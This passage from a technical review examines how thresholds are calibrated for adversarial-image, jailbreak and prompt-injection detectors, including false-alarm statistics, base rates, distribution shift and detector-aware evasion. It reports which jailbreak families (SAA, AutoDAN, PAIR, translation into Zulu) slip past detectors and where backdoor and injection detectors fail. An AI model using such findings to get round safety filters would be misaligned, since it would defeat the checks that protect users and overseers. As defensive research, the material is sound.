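mean = ℓ / (n + 1) and standard deviation = √( ℓ(n + 1 − ℓ) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)) )

With 200 calibration inputs and a 5% limit, ℓ is 10 and the true false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The rate is between 2.7% and 7.7% for about 90% of calibration sets and exceeds the limit for about 45%.

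A measured false-alarm rate varies even more than the true rate because the test set is also finite, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) notes. Testing on 500 normal inputs raises the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.8 points. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used 200 normal prompts to set thresholds for jailbreak detectors, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. They treated measured rates of up to about 9% as possibly due to chance.

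The table applies the same formula to other limits and set sizes.

| Limit | Calibration inputs | Rank of the threshold | Standard deviation of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 191 | 1.5 points |
| 5% | 1,000 | 951 | 0.69 points |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 0.99 points |
| 1% | 1,000 | 991 | 0.31 points |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,901 | 0.10 points |
| 0.1% | 999 | 999 | 0.10 points |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9,991 | 0.03 points |

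A false-alarm limit of 1% requires at least 99 calibration inputs, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer, k equals n + 1, but there are only n scores, so the only threshold that keeps the guarantee is one that flags nothing. Even the minimum number of inputs is a poor choice, because the threshold is then the highest calibration score, and about one calibration set in seven gives a true false-alarm rate more than twice the limit.

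The relative spread is roughly 1/√(nα), so it depends on how many calibration scores lie beyond the threshold. With about ten such scores, the spread is about a third of the limit, and with about 100 it is about a tenth. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that 1,000 inputs are enough for most purposes. In their example with a 10% limit, the true rate is then typically between 8% and 12%. Stricter limits need more inputs. Bates and colleagues warn that with a 1% limit, the true rate can exceed 1.5% even with 1,600 inputs, and by their formula the chance of this is about 3%.

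A designer who can't collect more inputs can choose a higher rank for the threshold. With 200 inputs, using the 195th score instead of the 191st reduces the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% from 45% to 6%. The average rate falls to 3%, but the detector will catch fewer attacks. This correction works for a limit the designer chose in advance. Bates and colleagues also derive corrections that hold for every threshold at once, so a designer can look at the scores before choosing. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, one of these raises a p-value of 2.5% to 3.8%.

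### False alarms when attacks are rare

How low the limit should be depends largely on how rare attacks are. Suppose that a service receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks, and that its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Each day it produces

100 × 0.90 = 90 hits and 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms

so only about one alarm in 112 is an attack. Ignoring the rarity of attacks when judging such a detector is known as the base-rate fallacy. The next table varies the false-positive rate and keeps the detection rate at 90%.

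| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are attacks | Fewest calibration inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% | 19 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | 9,999 |

Improving detection hardly changes these shares. At a false-positive rate of 1%, perfect detection would catch ten more attacks a day, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 5,000 false alarms.

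Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) reached the same conclusion for software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Detectors have not come close to that rate. Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) put most machine-learning intrusion detectors at around one false alarm in 100 normal events, with rare exceptions at one in 1,000.

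The table also overstates the benefit of strict limits, because a higher threshold catches fewer attacks. MTK, one of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, compares a prompt's representation inside a language model with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. On Meta's Llama-3, its average detection rate over twelve kinds of jailbreak was 74% at a 5% false-alarm limit and 17% at a 1% limit. In the service described above, the stricter limit would cut false alarms from about 50,000 to 10,000 a day and detected attacks from 74 to 17. The share of alarms that are attacks would rise only from 0.15% to 0.17%.

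### What limit a deployment can bear

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person reviews each one for a minute, 10,000 alarms take 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. Reviewers may also stop paying attention. Axelsson cites studies of power station and paper mill operators suggesting that most people lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false, though he knew of no such experiments in computer security.

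By contrast, *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) prefers having analysts sort through false alarms to missing an attack. Its detector, which looks for malicious commands that attackers give to a computer's own tools, produced far more false alarms than its designers had expected. They attribute this to the low base rate of attacks, but still advise against lowering the false-positive rate much further. That is sensible where a missed attack would do great harm and there are few enough alarms to check. But if only 90 of 10,000 daily alarms are real, it is hard to see how analysts would find them.

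If the system automatically refuses flagged inputs, each false alarm blocks a user's harmless prompt. Someone who sends 20 harmless prompts a day would have one refused about every day at a 5% false-alarm rate, every five days at 1%, and every 50 days at 0.1%.

A service can tolerate a higher false-alarm rate if an alarm only triggers a slower automatic check. If this check clears 99% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the hits, 100 false alarms and 81 hits remain each day. The check would probably clear a smaller share of false alarms than its results on ordinary inputs suggest, because the inputs that reach it are unusual. Its designer should therefore calibrate it on the detector's false alarms.

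Another option is to limit the share of alarms that are false, instead of the share of normal inputs that cause alarms. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for this, works with conformal p-values. The procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs from lowest to highest and finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most rq/m, where q is the acceptable share of false alarms. It flags the r inputs with the lowest p-values. The guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets.

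For a batch of a million inputs with q at 50%, flagging 100 requires the 100th-lowest p-value to be at most 100 × 0.5 / 1,000,000, or 0.005%. With n calibration inputs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so n must be at least 19,999. The attacks must also score higher than nearly all normal inputs, or the procedure may flag nothing.

### Separate thresholds for classes or groups

A single threshold limits the false-positive rate only on average over all normal inputs. As Angelopoulos and Bates explain, all the false positives could fall on one group. If 90% of prompts are in English and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, it could wrongly flag 41% of prompts in other languages and still have an overall false-positive rate of 5%.

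Their solution is to apply the rank rule separately within each group, which limits the false-positive rate in each. The detector must assign each input to a group when it arrives. It can't use an image's true label, which is unknown at that point, but it can use the classifier's predicted label.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector in which a second network checks the classifier's prediction. Each predicted label's threshold is the 95th percentile of its clean calibration scores, and labels with fewer than 20 calibration inputs use a common threshold. The overall false-positive rate was between 5.1% and 5.6% on three image datasets. Twenty inputs is a low minimum, though, because under the rank rule about 12% of calibration sets of that size would give the label a true false-positive rate above 10%.

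Separate thresholds therefore need much more data. Setting them for ten groups takes 10,000 inputs to match the precision that a single threshold gets from 1,000. Separate thresholds also make false-alarm rates more equal across groups, but they don't do the same for detection rates. A group whose normal inputs score high gets a high threshold, which makes attacks in that group easier to miss. An attacker who can choose the group, for instance by writing in another language, has good reason to choose that one. Separate thresholds are worth having where normal scores clearly differ between groups and each group has enough inputs, but a designer should also check detection within each group.

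### What normal inputs leave open

A threshold chosen using one set of normal inputs limits the false-positive rate whatever attack comes next, because false alarms depend only on the threshold and how normal inputs score. The detection rate also depends on how the attack's inputs score, and normal inputs contain no information about that.

If a detector's scores were random numbers, the rank rule would still keep its false-positive rate to 5%, but the detector would catch only about 5% of the inputs from any attack. Some real scores do worse. The density-and-uncertainty detector described earlier had an AUROC of 0.03 on PGD images, so at a 5% limit it could catch no more than 3% or 4% of them.

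Angelopoulos and Bates advise choosing a score that separates normal inputs from the outliers one expects to see. For adversarial detectors, those outliers are mostly known attacks. So even when the threshold is set using only normal inputs, known attacks still influence which score is chosen.

The same score can separate one attack from clean images well and another poorly. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) measures where images fall in the internal space of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One simple distance had an AUROC of 0.94 on FGSM and 0.66 on C&W. A threshold set on clean images would be the same for both attacks, and so would the false-positive rate, but the detector would probably catch far fewer C&W images.

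Detection of a single type of attack can also vary widely between datasets. At a false-positive rate of 5%, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector caught 2.4% of the images from C&W-style attacks designed to evade it on SVHN, and 62% on STL-10, another set of photographs.

A detector with a good AUROC can still miss most attacks when the false-alarm limit is strict. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on Llama-3 using real users' harmless prompts, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate, and measured 3.2%. The detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks from AutoDAN, a method that evolves prompt templates. It caught 0.2% of those from SAA, which adds a suffix to the request, although its AUROC on SAA was 0.92. This is possible because an attack prompt that scores higher than 92% of normal prompts is still below a threshold that only the top 5% exceed.

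On Llama-2, an older model, MTK caught 11% of SAA prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. With only 200 calibration prompts, either false-positive rate could occur by chance. A designer could choose the higher rate and catch every SAA prompt in that test, but couldn't tell from the normal prompts that this would help.

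## Finding which attacks the score can miss

Known attacks influence what a designer chooses to measure. The designer usually also tries known attacks to decide which layers to use, how large a mutation to make, and whether high or low scores are suspicious.

### Where knowledge of attacks comes back in

The step size in the input-mutation detector is a good example. In the May paper, Wang and colleagues call a step size optimal if it gives the largest gap between the average sensitivities of normal and adversarial images. They measure the gap as a ratio and use step size 1, which gave the largest ratio on MNIST for all four attacks. The FGSM figures show how the choice works:

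| Step size | Normal average | FGSM average | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 4.86% | 37 | 4.7 points |
| 5 | 3.00% | 14.82% | 4.9 | 11.8 points |
| 10 | 6.31% | 19.34% | 3.1 | 13.0 points |

Without attack examples, a designer would have only the averages for normal inputs, which can't show which step size is better. The choice also depends on how the designer measures the gap, since the difference is largest at step size 10.

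Step size 1 suits these four attacks but might not suit others. For example, the backdoor images with a white square were more sensitive than clean images only under strong noise. Although that experiment measured neurons' outputs rather than label changes, a designer with those images would have had reason to prefer large mutations. The known attacks can also respond differently to step size. On CIFAR-10, increasing the step size from 1 to 10 lowers the average sensitivity of JSMA examples from 69.3% to 66.2% and raises that of C&W examples from 54.1% to 59.3%.

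The type of model mutation raises the same problem. In the December paper, Wang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, random weights give a higher AUROC than shuffled weights for FGSM (0.88 against 0.85) but a lower one for the black-box attack (0.84 against 0.87). Switching neurons reaches only 0.71 on the black-box attack. A designer might therefore choose a different mutation type depending on which attack was available, although the black-box examples came from a poor substitute model.

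A detector's layers can be chosen without using attack examples. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) attaches small networks to a classifier's layers, trains them on normal images to separate the classes, and keeps the layers that do this best. This avoids the problem in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, which used FGSM examples to set each layer's weight. But when Mizrahi and colleagues compared detectors, they picked whichever threshold gave the best result for each combination of attack, attack strength, classifier and dataset, which nobody can do for an attack that has not appeared yet.

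A detector labelled "attack-agnostic" may still have been tuned on one attack, so the label needs checking. Krakover and colleagues compare their CLIP detector with two versions of the Mahalanobis detector, one tuned to each attack and one they call attack-agnostic. Both versions have the same FGSM results on all four classifiers, which suggests that the attack-agnostic version was tuned on FGSM. On one classifier, the attack-agnostic version has an AUROC of 0.92 on FGSM and 0.13 on PGD.

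*Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) treats attacks as anomalies and measures how far an image departs from normal statistics. One of its two measurements uses the least significant components of an image, much like the Hendrycks and Gimpel detector that depended on MNIST's blank edges. The other measures the curvature of the loss around the image. The average AUROC is 0.95 on CIFAR-10, 0.90 on CIFAR-100 and 0.98 on SVHN. These are good results, but the method uses these two statistics, out of all those an image has, because adversarial changes disturb them.

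### Designs that learn only from normal inputs

Feature squeezing flags an image if simplifying it changes the classifier's output too much. Developers can use normal images to set the threshold and measure how much simplification the classifier tolerates, but not to find out how much it takes to undo an attack. The score stays low if the classifier still gives the wrong label after the image is simplified, which may happen when the attack has pushed the image far past the decision boundary.

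MagNet, which Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen proposed in 2017, uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. After training on normal images only, an autoencoder should rebuild normal images well and altered ones badly. AEAE, a similar detector in the comparison by Mizrahi and colleagues, measures the error in the rebuilt image and how much the classifier's output changes when the rebuilt image replaces the original. Normal images determine the autoencoder's weights and the usual range of both measurements. An attack leaves the score unchanged if the autoencoder reproduces the attack's changes faithfully and the classifier gives the rebuilt image the same wrong label. Very small changes also add little to the rebuilding error.

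These two designs should therefore respond differently to the size of a change. The table shows that they do against PGD on one classifier, VGG-16, with the change to each pixel capped at 8/255 or 16/255. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real attacks. If half of the images are attacks, a detector that flags everything scores 67%.

| Dataset | Feature squeezing, 8/255 | Feature squeezing, 16/255 | AEAE, 8/255 | AEAE, 16/255 |
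|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79% | 75% | 82% | 98% |
| Mammals | 83% | 70% | 99% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet, six classes | 84% | 70% | 88% | 99% |

Doubling the cap makes the attack easier for AEAE to detect but harder for feature squeezing. AEAE never did worse at the larger cap in the tests, which also covered C&W and AutoAttack. It was weakest against C&W, scoring 66.8% at both caps on the ImageNet classes with another classifier, ResNet-50, which is no better than flagging everything. All these figures are optimistic because each uses the best threshold for that attack.

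**JTLA**, which did badly on PGD in Long and colleagues' comparison, comes from Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*. At each layer of the classifier, it finds the k normal images whose internal values are closest to the input's and counts their labels. It then compares these counts with the usual ones for inputs that get the same predicted label:

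T = Σᵢ kᵢ · ln( kᵢ / (k · πᵢ) )

Here kᵢ is the number of neighbours with label i, and πᵢ is the usual share of that label. Suppose the neighbours of images labelled "cat" are normally 90% cats and 10% dogs, and k is 10. Nine cats and one dog give T = 0, while five of each give T = 5.1. Ten cats give T = 1.1, because T measures departures from the usual mix in either direction.

JTLA turns the values of T into p-values, combines them across layers and flags inputs whose final score is too high. The usual label shares, the p-values and the threshold all come from normal images with known labels. Raghuram and colleagues set the threshold on the same images they use for the other steps, so the rank rule's exact false-positive guarantee doesn't apply. JTLA misses an attack image if the image's neighbours have the usual mix of labels in every layer.

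The final score also assumes that an adversarial example starts as a real image of some class, as it normally does. JTLA therefore compares the input with every label it might truly have, as well as the predicted label. Raghuram and colleagues propose separate scoring rules for adversarial inputs and for inputs from outside the training data. An attacker who starts from random noise instead of a real image would break the assumption behind the rule for adversarial inputs.

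**Krakover and colleagues' CLIP detector** uses no examples from the classifier it protects. It measures how closely an image matches ten captions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", in CLIP's internal space. The designer computes the mean and spread of each match over 200 clean images. The score is the weighted sum of the ten matches that varies most among those images.

Krakover and colleagues chose the captions by hand, based on how well each one separated clean from attacked images in a validation set. The caption "A noisy image" was useless against every attack, though it sounds as suitable as the ones they chose. They also used attacked images to choose the weighted sum over three simpler ways of combining the matches. Clean images alone can't determine which end of the scale is suspicious, because reversing the sign of every weight gives a sum that varies exactly as much.

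An attack can change the matches without changing the score. If there were only two captions with equal weights, an attack could raise one match by one standard deviation and lower the other by the same amount, and the sum would stay the same. The real detector does worst on C&W and DeepFool. Across four classifiers, its AUROC is between 0.63 and 0.86 on C&W, compared with 0.94 to 0.996 on FGSM. Krakover and colleagues explain that C&W and DeepFool put much of their change along the edges of objects, whereas the other attacks add something closer to random noise, to which CLIP is sensitive.

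In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead start from one known attack, such as FGSM, and estimate the mean and covariance of the changes it makes. They vary both at random, add the resulting noise to normal images and train a detector on these imitation attacks. They also confine the noise to small, detailed areas, because attacks that use image-generating models tend to concentrate their changes there.

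The paper argues that all attacks under the same size limit produce similar noise, so training on enough variations of one attack will cover the rest. But its definition of "similar" requires only that the difference has a finite bound, and it doesn't specify how widely the designer must vary the noise. The paper also highlights an AUROC of 0.99 on an unseen attack, but that attack is a variant of FGSM. The method does at least make its assumption about future attacks easy to see.

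### Attacks that score lower than normal inputs

Both mutation detectors use a one-sided test, which flags an input only if it is more sensitive than normal. Attack examples that are less sensitive than normal will pass, however extreme their scores. A two-sided test flags extreme scores at both ends of the scale and splits the permitted false alarms between them. With 999 calibration scores and a 5% limit on false positives, it flags anything above the 975th score or below the 25th, which gives a false-positive rate of 2.5% at each end.

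Suppose scores for normal inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-positive rate for four invented attacks, whose scores also follow bell curves.

| Attack's average score | Standard deviation | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1 | 64% | 52% |
| −2 | 1 | About 0% | 52% |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | About 0% | About 0% |

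The two-sided test detects the low-scoring attack but lowers detection of the high-scoring one by 12 percentage points. That trade-off is reasonable if the designer is unsure which way a new attack will move the score. The test doesn't help detect an attack whose scores match the normal ones or cluster near their average.

To detect unusually low scores, a two-sided test also needs normal scores to be above the minimum. Many normal MNIST images keep the same label under small mutations, so their sensitivity is 0 and no attack image can score lower. Flagging every input with a score of 0 would cause far too many false alarms. A finer measurement, such as the change in the neurons' outputs, leaves more room for lower scores and might catch the backdoor images under weak noise.

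Researchers who detect unfamiliar images with generative models have argued about this choice. A generative model estimates how likely an image is under the training distribution, and the traditional test flags images with low likelihood. But Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that such models can give unrelated images a higher likelihood than their own training data. For example, a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gives a higher likelihood to SVHN's images of house numbers.

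The most likely outcome can still be abnormal. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. It is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 90 heads. Yet 100 heads in a row should occur only about once in 38,000 attempts, because there are vastly more sequences with roughly 90 heads. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore test whether an input's likelihood is typical, and treat a likelihood that is too high as suspicious too. This test detected the unfamiliar images in several cases where checking only for low likelihood had failed.

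Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, doubt the explanation. They argue that CIFAR-10's true distribution would never produce an image of a house number, so a perfect model would give such an image a likelihood of zero, and the high likelihoods are errors in the model. On their account, a typicality test may help because it corrects for those errors. The two-sided test is useful either way, but success on one set of unfamiliar images doesn't show that it will work on every set.

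### No score works against every alternative

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a universal outlier test is impossible. For almost any score, some distribution of inputs differs from the normal one but is flagged at the same rate as normal inputs at every threshold. On those inputs, the detector does no better than flagging at random.

A small example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose there are four equally common normal inputs, a, b, c and d. The score is 1 for a and b, and 5 for c and d. A different source produces only a and c, each half the time, so half of its inputs also score 1 and half score 5. A threshold of 3 flags half of the inputs from either source, and no other threshold separates the two sources.

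The proof assumes that different inputs can share a score, which is true of any practical detector that reduces an image to one number. It holds even if the designer knows the distribution of normal inputs perfectly, so more data would not solve the problem. Combining several measurements into a single score would not solve it either.

Despite this result, a score could still detect every adversarial example and fail only against other distributions. In the example, the undetectable source produces only ordinary inputs, and the model may get all of them right. An adversarial example has to cause an error, and usually has to stay close to a real image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers must state which alternative distributions they want to detect. Their theorem rules out a detector for every kind of abnormal input, but not one for a stated family of attacks.

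The theorem also concerns decisions about one input at a time. Someone who looked at 20 inputs together would notice that b and d never appeared, which the normal source would produce only about once in a million times. But a detector that must accept or refuse each input as it arrives can't wait for such a pattern.

### Why robust detection implies robust classification

Restricting attacks to small changes makes the problem better defined but still very hard. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considers a classifier with a built-in detector. This system is robust on an image x at distance ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and either flags or correctly labels every altered image within ε of x. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 without refusing any input.

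The classifier handles an altered image x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts x̂, output its label.
2. If it flags x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

Suppose x̂ lies within ε/2 of a real image x on which the detector is robust. The search in step 2 must succeed, because x is within the search radius and the detector accepts it. The search may find another image first, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. Because the detector is robust on x, it must flag or correctly label every image within ε of x, so if it accepts this one, the label is right. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

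The theorem lets us compare claims about detectors with the much better tested results on robust classifiers. Because the search in step 2 is far too slow to run on a real neural network, the theorem doesn't provide a usable classifier or prove that robust detectors are impossible. Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier much more robust than the best then known. The table gives five examples, and the implied accuracy is a lower bound.

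| Detector | Dataset | ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5 (L∞) | 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (L∞) | 81% | 59% |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (L2) | 56% | 10% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (L2) | 67% | 54% |

For JTLA, the classifier's ordinary error was 5%, the detector missed up to 19% of attacks, and it wrongly flagged up to 20% of normal images. Subtracting all three from 100% gives 56%. It would be surprising if a simple statistical test on a network's internal values produced such a breakthrough. Tramèr thinks it more likely that the attacks in the original tests were too weak. Most of the papers had used a fixed set of attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, but Tramèr read their results as claims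 about all attacks.

JTLA's evaluation included a detector-aware attack, but the result on MNIST is implausible. The attack could change an image by up to 8.9 in straight-line distance, which is more than the average distance between an MNIST image and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore often replace one real digit with another, and no detector could recognise that as tampering.

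The argument has two gaps. A slow classifier might be much more robust than a fast one, although Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computation does. The theorem also requires a proper distance between inputs, so it doesn't cover stickers or patches measured by the number of neighbouring pixels they replace, and it has little bearing on a jailbreak that need not resemble any earlier prompt.

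More importantly for unseen attacks, the theorem concerns the worst image within ε, which an attacker who knows about the detector would look for. High detection rates on attacks that ignore the detector therefore don't contradict the theorem.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors in 2017, and all of them failed against attacks designed with knowledge of the detector. Later detectors that learn only from normal inputs have not clearly done better. Mizrahi and colleagues tested six detectors against attacks of this kind, and the best average F1 score was 71%. If half of the images are attacks, a detector with that score that caught every attack would also flag about 81% of normal images.

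Vashagh and Razavi-Far's November 2026 detector does better. It uses a second network to check the classifier's label. The table shows the share of successful detector-aware attacks that it flags at a 5% false-positive rate. The last column shows the best result among four older scores, including the classifier's confidence and a Mahalanobis distance, when an L∞ attacker targets each in turn.

| Dataset | New detector, three L∞ attacks | New detector, C&W-style L2 attack | Best older score, L∞ attack |
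|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 39% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| SVHN | 42–43% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | 47% | 62% | 0.2% |

Flagging about 40% of attacks is a large improvement on almost none, and two of the three L∞ attacks were not used in training. But all three have the same limit on the change to each pixel. When attacks are limited by total distance instead, the detector fails almost completely on two of the three datasets.

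The improvement also comes from training on attack examples. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the second network on detector-aware L∞ attacks. When they left out this training on CIFAR-10, the share of attacks that got past the detector rose from 54% to 99.8%. They set the thresholds using only clean images, but what the detector can recognise depends heavily on the attacks it was trained on.

A common reply is that a detector can be worth having even if a determined attacker would beat it, because it makes attacks harder. Tramèr's theorem gives this some support because it also works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a slow detector that is robust at ε. A defender with a detector might therefore withstand changes about twice as large as a defender with only a classifier.

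How much harder the detector makes an attack in practice depends on what happens after an alarm. On CIFAR-10, about 57% of the successful L∞ attack images get past the new detector. An attacker who can try again needs 1.75 such images on average for one success, instead of one, so the detector is little deterrent. If the first alarm closes the attacker's account, the chance of getting ten images through in a row is about 0.4%, assuming the results are independent. The detector is then a serious obstacle, unless the attacker has a copy of it and can discard the images it flags before sending any. Switching to the C&W-style attack would also remove most of the obstacle, since about 96% of those images get through and the chance of ten in a row is 64%.

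## Keeping the threshold valid when normal inputs change

The rank rule limits false alarms only if new normal inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. Once a detector is in use, its users, their languages and the model it protects can change, and any such change can shift the scores of normal inputs.

### How a 5% limit becomes 20%

Suppose a detector's scores for harmless prompts follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so a threshold of 13.3 flags 5% of them. The service then opens in another country, where harmless prompts average 11.6 with the same spread. The threshold is 1.65 standard deviations above the old average but only 0.85 above the new one, so the detector flags 20% of the new users' prompts. If these users send half of all prompts, the overall false-positive rate is about 12%.

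A wider spread of scores also raises the false-positive rate. If the average stayed at 10 and the standard deviation rose to 3.9, the threshold would again flag 20% of normal inputs. The rate grows by a larger factor when the limit is stricter. With a 1% limit, the threshold is 14.65, and the same shift in the average raises the false-positive rate to 6.4%. Scores can also fall, which leaves the threshold higher than necessary, so the detector misses attacks it could have caught.

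A new camera with a noisier sensor adds grain to every photograph, which would raise the scores of a detector that relies on the grain FGSM leaves. Language matters too. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares models that classify text as safe or unsafe, and one of them, WildGuard-7B, has an F1 score of 94% in English and 17% in Arabic. (The drop doesn't show whether missed attacks or false alarms increased.)

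Even a change in what people use a model for can make a threshold unreliable. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) looks for activated backdoors in language models that use speculative decoding, where a small draft model proposes the next few words and the main model accepts or rejects them. An activated backdoor usually lowers the acceptance rate, because a clean draft model doesn't predict the attacker's text. But the rate also varies by task. On normal inputs, it averaged about 83% for maths problems and 68% for summaries. The score still separated triggered inputs from normal ones, with an AUROC of 1.00 for maths and 0.87 for summaries, but a threshold suited to maths would flag many ordinary summaries.

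Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured the damage for three published detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a language model will read. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts and then kept it for other harmless text:

| Detector | Original prompts | Emails and tables | Prompts containing trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 1.0% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
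| Prompt-Guard-2, larger version | 1.0% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller version | 1.0% | 2.7% | 13.0% |

Only about four of the 399 scores lay above each threshold, so chance could easily have doubled a false-positive rate, but it can't explain a fortyfold rise. The prompts in the last column come from a set that researchers built to provoke false alarms, but emails and tables are the sort of text such a detector would screen every day.

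The problem extends beyond text. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) studied detectors of unfamiliar inputs in 96 settings with images, text and documents. Thresholds set on training data to flag at most 10% of normal inputs flagged 19.4% of them in testing. Correcting for a shift in the average of the inputs' features did not help, because the change was in their spread.

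### Curated prompts and real users

In November 2026, Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether jailbreak detector thresholds set on prompts collected by researchers still work on prompts typed by real users. Four of their detectors use a language model's internal signals. One is MTK, described earlier. Another, GradSafe, also compares a prompt with reference prompts, but it uses the model's gradients. HiddenDetect checks the hidden layers for signs of refusal, and a linear probe applies logistic regression to one layer. The fifth detector, a simple baseline, measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text improbable.

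They tested all five detectors on four open chat models, Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, against twelve families of jailbreaks. These included meaningless suffixes, translation into Zulu, persuasive rewording and splitting a request into smaller parts. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detectors.

Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold twice, once on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and once on about 1,000 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real chatbot users. The table shows how thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate on Dolly performed on 500 harmless ToxicChat prompts.

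| Detector | False-positive rate on real users' prompts, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% |
| Perplexity | 12.2–17.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% |

On WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts, the rate was above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little. ToxicChat samples of the same size as the Dolly sample gave MTK a lower false-positive rate, so the Dolly sample's small size wasn't the cause either.

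This is partly because MTK and the linear probe also use Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which lowers the scores of other Dolly prompts. But GradSafe and perplexity also exceeded the limit on all four models, so real users' prompts must differ from curated ones in other ways too. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though still imperfectly.

A threshold that is too low also makes a detector look better at catching attacks. On Llama-2, the linear probe caught 95% of jailbreaks on average with the Dolly threshold and 71% with the ToxicChat threshold. Detection rates from papers that calibrate on curated prompts may therefore be higher than a service can achieve within its false-alarm limit.

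### A high AUROC with almost no detection

Calibrating on ToxicChat brought MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but MTK then missed almost all attacks from some jailbreak families. The table gives detection rates at the new thresholds, with AUROC in brackets. Besides SAA and AutoDAN, it includes DrAttack, which splits up the request, and PAIR, which uses a second language model to refine it.

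| Family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11% (0.94) | 0.2% (0.92) | 100% (0.98) | 3% (0.85) |
| Zulu | 3% (0.90) | 75% (0.98) | 69% (0.96) | 11% (0.87) |
| AutoDAN | 94% (0.97) | 96% (0.98) | 11% (0.93) | 74% (0.96) |
| DrAttack | 58% (0.92) | 86% (0.96) | 12% (0.93) | 79% (0.96) |
| PAIR | 77% (0.94) | 83% (0.96) | 91% (0.98) | 73% (0.94) |

AutoDAN on Mistral and PAIR on Llama-2 have nearly the same AUROC, yet MTK catches 11% of one and 77% of the other. A sketch of the score distributions shows how this can happen. Suppose that 100 normal prompts and 100 prompts from each of two invented attacks have these scores:

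| Score | Normal | Clustered attack | Spread-out attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2–4 | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| 4–6 | 12 | 0 | 20 |
| 6–8 | 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 8–10 | 5 | 0 | 75 |

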